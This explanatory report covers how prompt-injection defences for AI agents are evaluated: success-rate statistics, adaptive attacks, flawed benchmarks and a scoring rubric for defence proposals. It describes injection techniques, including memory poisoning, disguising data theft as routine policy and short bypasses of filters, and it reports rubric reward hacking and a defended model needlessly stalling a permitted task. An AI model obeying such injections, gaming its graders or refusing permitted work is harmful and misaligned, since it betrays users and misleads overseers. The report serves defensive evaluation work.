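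A similar test for prompt injection could reject a filter that known attacks defeat, without suggesting that the remaining filters are robust.

### Whether developers expect a cure

OpenAI, like the NCSC, doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully solved. It wrote in December 2025 that it aims to keep increasing the effort and resources that attacks require. It also wants users to be able to trust an agent as they would a capable, security-conscious colleague, which is a high standard but does not guarantee that every attack will fail.

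In November 2025, Anthropic called prompt injection "far from" solved. Its best browser configuration still let through 1.4% of attacks, and the company described even a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk. But it does not say that a full solution is impossible, and it hopes for agents that can do valuable work without significant risk from injection.

According to Willison, Anthropic's Cat Wu said in July 2026, "we've pretty much mitigated every attack." In August, the company wrote more cautiously that auto mode relies on classifiers and "does not eliminate risk".

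For Google, the closest evidence is the November 2026 study by Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which is research and not a statement of company policy. Some of its attacks succeeded even with Google's external protections switched on, so the risk remains and Google is still managing it.

OpenAI and Anthropic also advise users to take precautions. OpenAI recommends keeping the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and avoiding broad requests, such as asking it to review all emails and do whatever is necessary. Anthropic still tells users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

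## Measuring how robust a defence is

An attack success rate depends on the test as well as the defence. Testers choose which attacks to run, how many attempts to allow, which tasks to inject and what counts as a success. The rate means little unless they also run the same attacks with no defence installed, for comparison.

The same defence can look strong or weak depending on the injected task. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested published defences on 13 datasets. One of them, PISanitizer, removes suspected injections before the model reads the text. In one test, the model answered questions from retrieved documents, and the injected tasks included adding a phishing link and faking a system error. PISanitizer cut the success rate of a hand-written attack from 68% to 5%. When the injected task was instead to give a wrong answer to the user's question, attacks succeeded 81% of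 the time without PISanitizer and 67% with it. For this task, the attacker could use a plausible false statement instead of an instruction.

The measured success rate of an attack also depends on how success is defined. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) found a flaw in Agent Security Bench, a benchmark that counts an attack as successful whenever the agent calls one of the attacker's tools. The benchmark's software added those tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them. With the tools added, attacks on a GPT-4o agent succeeded in 74% of cases. When the agent could choose freely from the full list, which still included the attacker's tools, the rate fell to 9%.

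### Effectiveness and utility

Jia and colleagues judge a defence on its effectiveness against attacks and on the system's utility. For defences that change the prompt or the model, Jia and colleagues measure effectiveness by the attack success value:

ASV = (1/|*T*|) Σ *U*( *f*(*p*ₜ ‖ *z* ‖ *p*ₑ), *r*ₑ )

Here *f* is the defended model, *p*ₜ is the user's prompt, *z* is the separator, *p*ₑ is the injected prompt and *r*ₑ is the correct answer to the injected task. *U* scores the model's output against that answer, and the sum runs over the test cases in *T*. For a multiple-choice question, *U* is 1 or 0. Testers leave out cases where both tasks have the same correct answer, because the output would not show which task the model did.

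Utility uses the same scoring on a set *PR* of ordinary prompts *p* with known answers *r*:

utility = (1/|*PR*|) Σ *U*( *f*(*p*), *r* )

The StruQ and SecAlign papers had instead reported a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judging model prefers one model's response to another's. They compared the defended and undefended models with an old OpenAI model and found similar win rates. Jia and colleagues compared the defended models directly with the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found a difference that the comparison with the weak OpenAI model had hidden. StruQ won 21.6% of the comparisons and SecAlign 36.4%, whereas an equally good model would have won about half.

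For a detector *D*, which returns 1 when it flags a text and 0 when it doesn't, the two measures are

false positive rate = (1/|*X*|) Σ *D*(*x*)

false negative rate = (1/|*X*_c|) Σ ( 1 − *D*(*x* ‖ *z* ‖ *p*ₑ) )

where *X* is a set of clean texts and *X*_c is a set of pairs, each a clean text and an injected prompt. The separator *z* appears in the second formula, so a detector has a different false negative rate for each attack. An attacker will use the attack with the highest one. Jia and colleagues therefore want developers to test hand-written attacks, optimised attacks and their own best effort at an attack adapted to the defence.

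A utility test can also be too narrow. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Nemotron with SecAlign++, the method behind Meta SecAlign. Doubling the training length cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 4.0% to 0.7%, but it also cut the model's score on a test of basic Python programming from 64.6% to 13.4%. Scores on most tests of tool use fell only slightly, so a developer who measured utility only on those would have missed most of the damage.

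Dhouib and colleagues also describe a failure that appears only in certain tasks. An undefended model used its tools to fetch a verification code and changed the user's password. A defended model stopped and asked the user for the code, although the user had told it to finish the job alone. Benchmarks such as AgentDyn, which include helpful third-party instructions, can detect this failure.

### A perfect ranking that misses 69% of attacks

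Attention Tracker detects injections by examining a model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. An injection tends to draw attention away from the user's instruction, so the detector flags the text if too little attention remains on that instruction.

Attention Tracker's developers evaluated it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious text a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. On MMLU-PI, Jia and colleagues' benchmark of multiple-choice questions, Attention Tracker had an AUC of 1.00 but missed 69% of the injections.

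Both figures can be true because a detector needs a cut-off as well as a ranking. If clean emails get suspicion scores of 0.1 to 0.2 and malicious ones get 0.3 to 0.7, the ranking is perfect, but a detector with a cut-off of 0.6 still misses most of the attacks. A cut-off of 0.25 would catch them all, but the developer has to choose it in advance, and the right value for one kind of text may be wrong for another. Attention Tracker made no errors on Jia and colleagues' other benchmark, but in Geng and colleagues' tests it blocked so much clean text that the average score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.74 to 0.15.

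PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 on one of Jia and colleagues' benchmarks but flagged 89% of the clean texts. Anyone comparing detectors therefore needs their false positive and false negative rates at the cut-off the product will use.

Those rates still describe only the attacks in the test. When Jia and colleagues optimised the separator to evade Attention Tracker, the detector missed every injection on MMLU-PI and 66% on the benchmark where it had made no errors. When the search could also rewrite the injected instruction, that 66% rose to 96%. Every text that evaded the detector also made the model carry out the injected task. The model was small and the attacks covered only 25 and 50 cases, but the rise from zero errors is too large to be due to chance.

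### One attempt, ten attempts, a hundred

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the model's results on a Gray Swan benchmark. The table compares them with what the formula predicts from the single-attempt result.

| Attempts | Reported success rate | Predicted from 4.7% per attempt |
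|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The prediction is fairly close at ten attempts but far too high at a hundred, most likely because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Attacks break the easy ones early, so the later attempts are on scenarios where the chance of success is well below 4.7%.

A simple model with two kinds of scenario fits the figures well. Suppose 37% of scenarios resist every attack in the benchmark, and each attempt on the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success. The success rate after *k* attempts is then 0.63 × (1 − 0.925ᵏ), which gives 4.7%, 34% and 63% for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Three figures are too few to confirm this model. The curve would also flatten if the attempts resembled one another, because an attacker gains little by repeating a failed idea. If the model is right, a thousand attempts of the same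 sort would do no better than a hundred, but a new sort of attack might break the remaining 37%.

An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts, so a developer has to measure the attack success rate over many attempts rather than calculate it from the rate for one.

These figures are also easy to take out of context. The attacks came from a public contest, and Gray Swan had selected ones that worked on several models, so they were strong but not adapted to this one. In the model's system card, Anthropic charts one version of the benchmark with only indirect injection and another that adds direct injection and jailbreaks, so the 4.7% may not describe indirect injection alone. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the three figures to a separate test, in which Gray Swan's adaptive attacker, Shade, targeted a coding agent. The card's figures for that test are much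 lower. With extended reasoning, 0.3% of single attempts succeeded, and Shade succeeded within 200 attempts in 10.0% of scenarios. Without it, the figures were 0.7% and 17.5%. The formula would have predicted 45% and 75% at 200 attempts, so difficulty seems to have varied widely in that test too.

Newer models do better, at least on the newer benchmark of indirect injections that Anthropic uses. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these results:

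| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic later called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on this benchmark. The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 33.6% for Opus 4.5 come from different attacks with different numbers of attempts, so their ratio does not measure the improvement.

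### What zero successes can show

A developer who runs 300 attacks and sees none succeed has not shown that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

With 95% confidence, the true rate is therefore below about 1%. For *n* trials, this upper bound is approximately 3/*n*, which gives 2.3% for Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios.

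The calculation assumes that the trials are independent random draws from the same source as future attacks, but in practice they often aren't. A tester might make 300 trials by placing each of ten injections in thirty inboxes. If success depends mainly on the injection's wording, these are closer to ten independent trials than to 300, and zero successes in ten trials rules out only success rates above 26%.

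An attacker can search for a wording that works rather than pick wordings at random. Suppose one wording in a thousand reliably gets past a filter. A test of 300 random wordings has a 74% chance of missing all of them. The developer then reports an attack success rate below 1%, which is correct for random wordings. But an attacker with a copy of the filter tries a few thousand wordings on it privately, finds one that works and sends only that one.

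Anthropic's tests of models that operate a computer through its screen show that an attack success rate of zero may be a poor guide to later results. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted Shade in every scenario, even with 200 attempts and no added safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the model had "saturated" the benchmark, meaning that the test was now too easy to be informative, and planned to develop stronger attacks. VentureBeat reports that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, in this kind of environment. When attackers had up to 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Stronger attacks seem a likelier explanation for the increase than a weaker model.

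These screen tests probably also used few scenarios. All their rates for 200 attempts are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests 14 scenarios. Zero out of 14 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%, even for scenarios of the same kind.

### Attacks that could never have worked

A defence gets undeserved credit when the attack would have failed without it. RAISED, the defence that Dhouib and colleagues propose, trains a model to respond to text with an injection as the original model would respond to the same text without one. On the open model Gemma, it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0%, with almost no loss of utility. It also cut the rate to 0.0% on both versions of a second benchmark, InjecAgent. But the rates there were only 1.0% and 0.4% without RAISED, so that result is almost no evidence for the defence.

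The same problem can make a defence look robust to adaptive attacks. Dhouib and colleagues tried to attack their models with PISmith. In most combinations of model and defence, no attack succeeded, so PISmith's reward stayed at zero and could not distinguish better attempts from worse ones. They left out these results, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and claimed robustness only to static attacks.

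More developers should show this restraint, which leaves open whether adaptive attacks would defeat the defence. An attack program's failure counts in the defence's favour only if the program has succeeded against something else, preferably the same model without the defence.

### Benchmarks that a simple defence can beat

Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a simple defence, the Sanitizer, to test how demanding the public benchmarks were. It uses a language model, given the user's task, to rewrite each tool's output without anything that looks like an injection. With GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 58% to zero. The rate was also zero, or close to it, on two other benchmarks. In the paper's summary, the researchers claim perfect security on a fourth, Agent Security Bench, but their results show a 16% attack success rate there, which they attribute to attacker tools that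 do nothing visibly harmful.

If a simple prompt stops every attack in a benchmark, the benchmark can't show whether a more elaborate defence is any better. Bhagwatkar and colleagues therefore attacked two defences in AgentDojo's Slack environment in three stages, moving to the next only when the previous one failed. They started with a standard attack, then tried seven templates that disguised the injection as trustworthy background information, sometimes beside an obvious decoy for the filter to remove. In the last stage, a language model given information about the defence revised the injection up to ten times.

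The attack success rate against the Sanitizer rose from zero with the standard attack to 12.5% after the templates and 30% after the revisions. Against PromptArmor, it rose from 8% to 72% and then 75.5%. The standard attack alone would have made the two defences look much more alike. The Sanitizer's own developers ran this test and used only ten revisions, so a determined attacker could probably succeed more than 30% of the time.

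Geng and colleagues found similar gaps with other defences. Their adaptive attacker uses a small language model to rewrite the injection in ten styles, such as an author's note or a system update. It makes an attempt subtler if the defence blocks it, and more forceful if the target model ignores it. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets, with Qwen3-4B as the target model.

| Defence | Score on ordinary tasks, no attack | Success of hand-written attack | Success of adaptive attack |
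|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 0.74 | 4% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | 0.58 | 7% | 21% |
| PromptArmor | 0.74 | 58% | 92% |
| PIGuard | 0.72 | 22% | 79% |
| Attention Tracker | 0.15 | 0% | 1% |

PISanitizer is clearly the best choice when judged by the hand-written attack and the ordinary tasks, but the adaptive attack removes most of its advantage. Only SecAlign++ combines a fairly low attack success rate with a usable model, and it loses about a fifth of the score on ordinary tasks.

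### Mistakes in the scoring

Geng and colleagues use a language model to judge whether a response completes the injected task. With no attack, the model classified about 1% of responses as successful attacks on average, and 13% for one combination of defence and dataset, because some honest answers resemble what the attacker wanted. The team checked 100 judgements by hand and found 98 correct. Errors of this size hardly affect a comparison between success rates of 86% and 21%, but they could account for all of a reported 1%.

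The direction of a grader's errors also matters. In its browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used a grading model that sometimes counted failed attacks as successful but almost never missed a successful one. Errors of this kind make the product look slightly less secure than it is, whereas missed successes make it look more secure.

AgentDojo checks results with ordinary code, which an injection cannot fool as it can a judging model, but these checks have errors of their own. In one task, the agent has to send a summary to a colleague, and the code checks that the colleague's inbox has gained exactly one message. Bhagwatkar and colleagues point out that an agent fails this check if it sends the right summary and one extra message. In other tasks, the injection overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so no agent could have completed them. Correcting these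 faults raised an undefended GPT-4o agent's completion rate for user tasks under attack from 61% to 72%.

### Refusals credited to the wrong component

A system with a filter can refuse a harmful request because the filter blocks it or because the model reads it and declines. The success rate for the whole system combines the two, and readers tend to credit the filter with both. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separated them. Its attacks were jailbreaks, but the same distinction applies to injections, which a filter can block or a model can ignore.

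When the filter blocks a prompt, it returns a fixed message and the model never receives the prompt. Zhang and colleagues counted exact copies of that message as the filter's refusals. A language model then picked out the refusals among the remaining responses, which had to be the model's own. The filter's share is

filter's refusals ÷ (filter's refusals + model's refusals)

WildGuard, a filter that reads only text, screened the inputs to two open models that also accept images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each test used 100 harmful requests.

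| What the filter read | Filter's refusals | Model's refusals | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The encoded request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the encoding | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The 99% figure can't occur in real use. It arises when an evaluator gives the filter the benchmark's original request instead of the disguised version an attacker would send. The measured attack success rate then drops from 25–48% to 1%, which looks like excellent detection. The mistake is easy to make because the reference software for this kind of test stores a single prompt for every stage, with no way to specify a different one for the filter. Four other published test programs had the same limitation. For ECSO, a defence that rechecks the model's answer using a caption of the image, correcting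 the mistake reduced the largest measured benefit from 63 percentage points to 3, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The 0%, by contrast, can happen to any deployed system. Zhang and colleagues also took plainly worded requests and sent each one both as text and as a picture of the same words. WildGuard blocked all 100 typed requests and none of the pictures. Llama Guard 3, another text filter, blocked 81 typed requests and none of the pictures. GuardReasoner-VL, which can read images, blocked 99 of each. The two text filters blocked no pictures because the software never passed them any to check. They let through 200 harmless requests sent as pictures for the same reason.

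The overall refusal rate can hide the fact that a filter contributes nothing. When the requests were in pictures, InternVL3-8B and the image-reading filter together refused all 100. With a text filter instead, the system still refused 91, but the model made all of those refusals. Attacks on Pixtral-12B, which answers such requests much more readily, succeeded 60% of the time with no filter, 59% and 61% with the two text filters, and 2% with the image-reading filter. A company that tested a text filter with a model that refuses most such requests, then switched to Pixtral-12B, would lose protection because the refusals had come from the first model.

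Zhang and colleagues chose this analysis after collecting the first data, so they wrote down their predictions and tested them on 20 new combinations, and the predictions held. They caution that the filter's share does not measure how much harm the filter prevents, since the model might have refused many of the same requests anyway. To measure the harm prevented, the developers of the inbox assistant would need to record which malicious emails the filter blocked and what the assistant did with the same emails when the filter was off.

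## A rubric for scoring defence proposals

Developers have to decide which defences to build before anyone can measure how often attacks succeed against them, and a buyer or reviewer may have to compare a two-page outline with a finished product. A rubric helps them judge consistently by listing criteria and describing what earns each score. Different graders then look for the same things, and anyone can see where a proposal lost marks.

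### Existing checklists

The best-known checklist for judging such defences comes from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) and concerns image classifiers. The paper collects mistakes that had led researchers to overrate their own defences. The most serious, which can invalidate a whole evaluation, include leaving out the threat model, using only attacks that take no account of the defence, and not reporting the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images.

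Many other items check whether the attack itself was working. A multi-step attack should succeed more often than a single-step one, and its success rate should rise to 100% as the tester lets it change the image more. If an attack fails either check, it is probably faulty, and its failure against the defence is not evidence that the defence works. Testers should also confirm that the attack succeeds against a similar model with no defence.

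Another item concerns averages. Suppose a tester tries two attacks on 20 inboxes. One breaks ten of them and the other breaks the remaining ten. Each attack has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both will break every inbox. Carlini and colleagues therefore want testers to take the worst result for each case before averaging:

robustness = (1/|*X*|) Σ minₐ *f*(*a*(*x*))

Here *x* is a test case from the set *X*, *a* ranges over the attacks, and *f* is 1 if the system resists and 0 if the attack succeeds. In the example, every inbox contributes 0, so the robustness is 0.

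Carlini and colleagues call their items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn readers not to follow them mechanically. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and one of the strongest defences of the time didn't satisfy them all. Carlini and colleagues also expected the common mistakes to change.

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers safeguards that stop users from getting harmful help from a model, which is closer to jailbreaking than to prompt injection. It has five principles and a template for developers to fill in. In the final step, developers explain in writing why their evidence is sufficient, and the institute suggests showing this explanation to outsiders for criticism.

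The nearest equivalent for prompt injection is a checklist in *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026). It classifies injections by nine two-way distinctions, such as whether the text comes from a source the system trusts, whether the attacker has split it across several inputs, and whether it takes effect only under some condition. Developers who follow the checklist state which kinds of injection they tested and which they leave out of scope. Taken two at a time, the nine distinctions make 36 pairs with four combinations each, or 144 combinations in all. Together, the nine benchmarks that Chang and colleagues examined left 19 of these untested.

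None of these checklists produces a score, and no scoring rubric for prompt injection defences seems to be in general use. The seven criteria below combine the 2019 checklist with what later researchers learned from breaking prompt injection defences.

### Seven criteria

| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | None | Names an attack, but not what the attacker knows or controls | Covers the attacker's aim, access and resources, but assumes they don't know the defence | Covers all of these for a realistic attacker who knows the defence |
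| Cause | Blocks one known attack text | Blocks text that resembles known attacks | Removes one route to the attacker's goal, but leaves others | Removes something that every attack on the stated goal needs |
| Variation | A small change of wording defeats it | Survives rewording, but a change of encoding or channel defeats it | Survives simple changes of all three, but a long search finds a way through | No change of wording, encoding or channel can help, for a reason the proposal gives |
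| Adaptive testing | No test, or only a rerun of the original attack | A fixed set of attacks | Attacks adapted to the defence, but no stated budget or no run against the undefended system | Adapted attacks with a stated budget, which do beat the undefended system |
| Ordinary use | Ignores the cost, or prevents the system's main job | Names a cost without measuring it, or measures a heavy one | Measures a tolerable cost on typical work | Measures a small cost, even on work that resembles an attack |
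| Damage on failure | The attacker can do whatever the system can, and nobody would notice | The same, but records would reveal it afterwards | A separate limit confines the damage | The worst outcome is minor or easy to reverse |
| Claims | Claims to stop prompt injection altogether | Claims more than the tests or the design support | Claims what they support, but omits important conditions | States the claim, its conditions and the known gaps |

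A defence can depend on a secret and still score 3 for its threat model. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A random marker generated for each request meets both conditions, but a filter's hidden word list fails the second because an attacker can discover it by sending one word at a time. The attacker in the threat model also has to be realistic. Otherwise, a developer could get full marks for a filter that blocks only one sentence by assuming that attackers will always use that sentence.

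An attacker can vary more than wording, encoding and channel. Chang and colleagues ran 40 cases from AgentDojo's office environment on an agent built on GPT-5.6-Luna, and no attack succeeded, with or without a defence. A language model then rewrote each case so that the injection was on the same topic as the user's request, took effect only under a condition, and altered the content of the agent's work without changing which tools it used. The attack success rate rose to 17.5% with no defence, 20% with MELON, 7.5% with PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL. Each case accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so the differences between defences are rough, but the original cases had shown no difference. A grader can use the nine distinctions to find variations to try.

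A failure may also cause damage later. Chang and colleagues describe an assistant with long-term memory that reads a malicious document and stores a rule from it. In a later session, the assistant may treat that rule as trusted guidance. A defence that only limits what untrusted text can do within one session does not prevent this, so graders should ask what an attacker can leave behind for later sessions.

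### Two scoring rules

Graders score the attack and the defence separately and never add the two scores, because an attack needs only one input that works, while a defence has to hold for every input. Many proposals open with a demonstration, and a grader who has just watched an assistant leak an invoice may rate the fix more highly as a result. Graders can score the attack from 0 to 3: 0 if nobody has shown it working, 1 if it works only on a toy system or with access that real attackers lack, 2 if it sometimes works on a real product, and 3 if a stranger could use it reliably. A high attack score shows that the problem is worth solving.

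The other rule caps the total. If the grader can state in one sentence how to get past the defence, the proposal can't score more than 5 out of 21. Writing *S* for the sum of the seven scores,

final score = min(*S*, 5) if there is a one-sentence bypass, and *S* if there isn't

The bypass must achieve the goal the defence is supposed to prevent, using only what a realistic attacker has. The cap applies at once if the bypass follows directly from the proposal's description, but if the bypass is only plausible, someone has to try it first.

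The cap of 5 is a choice. It is below the 7 that a proposal would get by scoring 1 on everything, but above zero because an easily bypassed filter may still stop copied attacks. Like FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, the cap can count against a defence, but avoiding it doesn't show that the defence is robust.

The cap is necessary because, in a plain sum, high scores on other criteria can offset a fatal weakness. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, measure this with "failure score retention", the largest share of marks an answer can keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. With seven equally weighted criteria, a proposal that scores 0 for variation and 3 for everything else keeps 18 of 21 marks, or 86%.

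Changing the weights would help only if people chose them well. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to the less essential criteria. The panel that decided which criteria were essential was five personas played by GPT-5.5, so this evidence is weaker than a human panel's would be.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that training a system to maximise a plain sum can make its answers worse. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer medical questions, rewarding it according to how many criteria each answer met. Its score on criteria of that kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by physicians to assess whether the answer got the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Tests on the untrained model's answers to 300 cases suggest why. Adding the name of a relevant item raised the reward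 by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

The researchers also tested the same criteria in groups, where an answer earned a group's marks only if it met every criterion in the group. With this change, the model recovered about a third of the loss. Their full method also gave each group a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's marks whatever else the answer contains. This brought the physicians' score back to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's.

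Other researchers use stricter rules. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), failing one essential criterion, or only partly meeting two, reduces the content score to zero. The benchmark Mind2Web 2, as described in *PPT-Eval* (2026), gives a task a score of zero if any critical part scores zero, and counts the other parts only when every critical part has passed.

### Three proposals for the inbox assistant

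Suppose the developers receive three proposals for stopping a stranger from obtaining the invoice. The details are invented.

The keyword filter blocks mail from unknown senders if it contains a phrase from published attacks, or the words "forward" and "invoice" together. Its developers report that it stopped 95% of 1,000 published attacks and flagged 0.1% of genuine emails. They say it may not stop new attacks.

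The trained classifier decodes common encodings, then scans messages and attachments. An adaptive search with 500 queries per inbox broke 95 of 100 undefended inboxes and 60 of 100 with the classifier installed. The classifier flags 2% of genuine emails, most of them from suppliers.

The third proposal has not been implemented. Ordinary code would block email to any address the user had not approved on a screen the assistant cannot operate. The assistant has no other way to contact anyone, and its summaries appear as plain text, so they can't leak data by loading an image. The defence does nothing about false summaries, a limitation disclosed in the proposal.

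| Criterion | Keyword filter | Trained classifier | Approved addresses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 3: the attacker knows the list | 3: the attacker has a copy | 3: the attacker knows the rule |
| Cause | 1: blocks familiar phrases | 1: blocks text like its training attacks | 3: the invoice can't reach a stranger without a new address |
| Variation | 0: a synonym gets through | 2: simple changes fail, but a search succeeds | 3: the code ignores what the email says |
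| Adaptive testing | 1: published attacks only | 3: stated budget, and the search beats the undefended system | 0: none |
| Ordinary use | 3: few false alarms, even on suppliers' mail | 1: many false alarms on suppliers' mail | 1: extra approvals, not measured |
| Damage on failure | 1: the invoice goes out, but the sent folder shows it | 1: the same | 2: a misled assistant can write only to approved contacts |
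| Claims | 3: limited to published attacks | 3: reports the 60% | 3: states what it leaves out |
| Plain sum | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| One-sentence bypass | "Write the request in another language." | None found | None found |
| Final score | 5 | 14 | 15 |

When the scores are simply added, the keyword filter is only two points behind the classifier, and a reader who saw only the totals might choose the filter because it is cheaper. Nine of its 12 points are for its threat model, low cost and modest claims. These are real merits, but they don't help it stop an injection written in Welsh.

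The classifier avoids the cap because getting past it took a search. A grader should still ask whether the developers tried presenting the theft as a routine step, for example by claiming that company policy is to copy every invoice to an archive address. If one such sentence worked reliably, the classifier's score would also fall to 5.

The classifier's 14 includes full marks for the quality of its tests, even though those tests show that an attacker can still break 60% of inboxes. The score reflects a well-tested and honestly presented defence, which may not be a strong one. The one-point gap between the classifier and the approved-address rule means little, since two graders could easily differ by more than that. The individual scores are more informative because they show that the classifier has a measured weakness, while the address rule has no test results.

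### Proposals written to please the grader

A developer who knows the criteria could raise a proposal's score without improving the defence, for example by copying a good threat model from another paper and listing every conceivable limitation.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a model to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the same model to grade each plan against ten criteria taken from a published paper. The frozen copy's scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps a stronger grader's scores no longer showed improvement. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. In early experiments, the plans also kept getting longer, because a longer plan is more likely to touch on each criterion, so Goel and colleagues penalised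 any plan over 750 words.

The main results come from the version of the model saved at step 100, before the two graders diverged. Machine-learning experts preferred this version's plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons, but preferred them for feasibility in only 36.4%, because the trained model's plans were more complicated. A rubric can therefore improve proposals overall while encouraging padding.

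A better grader doesn't solve this if the rubric has gaps. In one experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong models using a medical rubric preferred a trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, judges of the same class preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training had improved the qualities the rubric listed but damaged others, such as concision. A grader of defence proposals can check for similar gaps by ranking the proposals before opening the rubric, then investigating any large disagreement between that ranking and the rubric scores.

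The rubric's designers can also attack it themselves. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this for rubrics that a language model writes. One model writes an answer that gets full marks but does the task badly. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, against 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. A version that generated answers without trying to exploit the rubric reached 72.8%, so the deliberate attack accounted for much of the gain.

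These rubrics were for tasks such as mathematics, coding and chat, but the procedure also suits defence proposals. For example, a developer could score 3 for ordinary use by choosing test emails that the defence doesn't affect. Having the grader choose the emails would fix this.

### Graders who miss a bypass

The cap has no effect if the grader doesn't think of the bypass. The thirteen machine-learning defences that Tramèr, Carlini and their colleagues broke had all appeared at leading conferences, so expert reviewers had accepted them. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), no single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the team began by reading each paper for reasons the defence might still fail, then studied its code for more ideas.

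Suppose the approved-address proposal is changed so that the code allows email to anyone the user has written to before. The user no longer has to approve addresses, but the stranger can send a harmless question, wait for a reply, and then ask for the invoice in a second email. This bypass can be described in one sentence, so the changed proposal should score 5. A hasty grader might miss the bypass and give it at least the 15 points the original received.

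OpenAI's first fix for ShadowLeak, for example, was a rule against altering web addresses. A grader might have scored it well in August 2025, and would have applied the cap only if they knew the trick of preparing one address per letter or worked it out themselves.

The rubric should require each grader to spend a fixed time, perhaps an hour, trying to break the defence and to record the best attempt even if it fails, so that a blank entry means nobody tried. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers also try to break their own defences, since they are often best placed to find the weaknesses, and that they make it easy for outsiders to attack them.

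Using several graders helps if one confirmed bypass is enough to trigger the cap. If three graders each have a 40% chance of finding the bypass, and their chances are independent, at least one will find it with probability

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

Several graders are more likely than one to find a bypass, but averaging their scores would waste this advantage, because two graders who missed the bypass would outweigh the one who found it. More graders also produce more false reports. If ten graders each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly reporting a bypass in a sound proposal, at least one will do so about 40% of the time. Someone other than the grader who reported a bypass should therefore confirm that it works.

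### Language models as graders

A company with hundreds of proposals may want a language model to score them. On Goel and colleagues' research plans, three leading models voting together agreed only weakly with human experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The experts were also an imperfect standard, since they tended to count a criterion as met if the plan addressed it at all.

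Models can be too lenient when they grade a plan directly. Goel and colleagues found that their grader became stricter, and agreed more with stronger models, when it had to list the plan's weaknesses before scoring it. *FLAWS* (2025) cites a finding by Liu and Shah that models were poor at finding flaws when reviewing a whole paper but did better when told to look for errors. A model grading a defence should therefore try to write a bypass before it reads the criteria.

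A model that finds a flaw won't necessarily act on it. In *BadScientist* (2025), model reviewers often raised concerns about the integrity of fabricated papers and still recommended accepting them. Ordinary code should apply the cap, so that a model can't award 15 points after recording a confirmed bypass.

The wording of the criteria can matter more than the choice of model. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had three Claude models grade security reports, some with planted flaws. With specific yes-or-no checks written by hand, each model passed at least 95.8% of the correct reports. On a vague scale from 1 to 5, where only a 5 counted as a pass, the models passed 12.5%, 56.2% and 79.2% of them. A scale from 0 to 3 could fail the same way if its levels had no descriptions.

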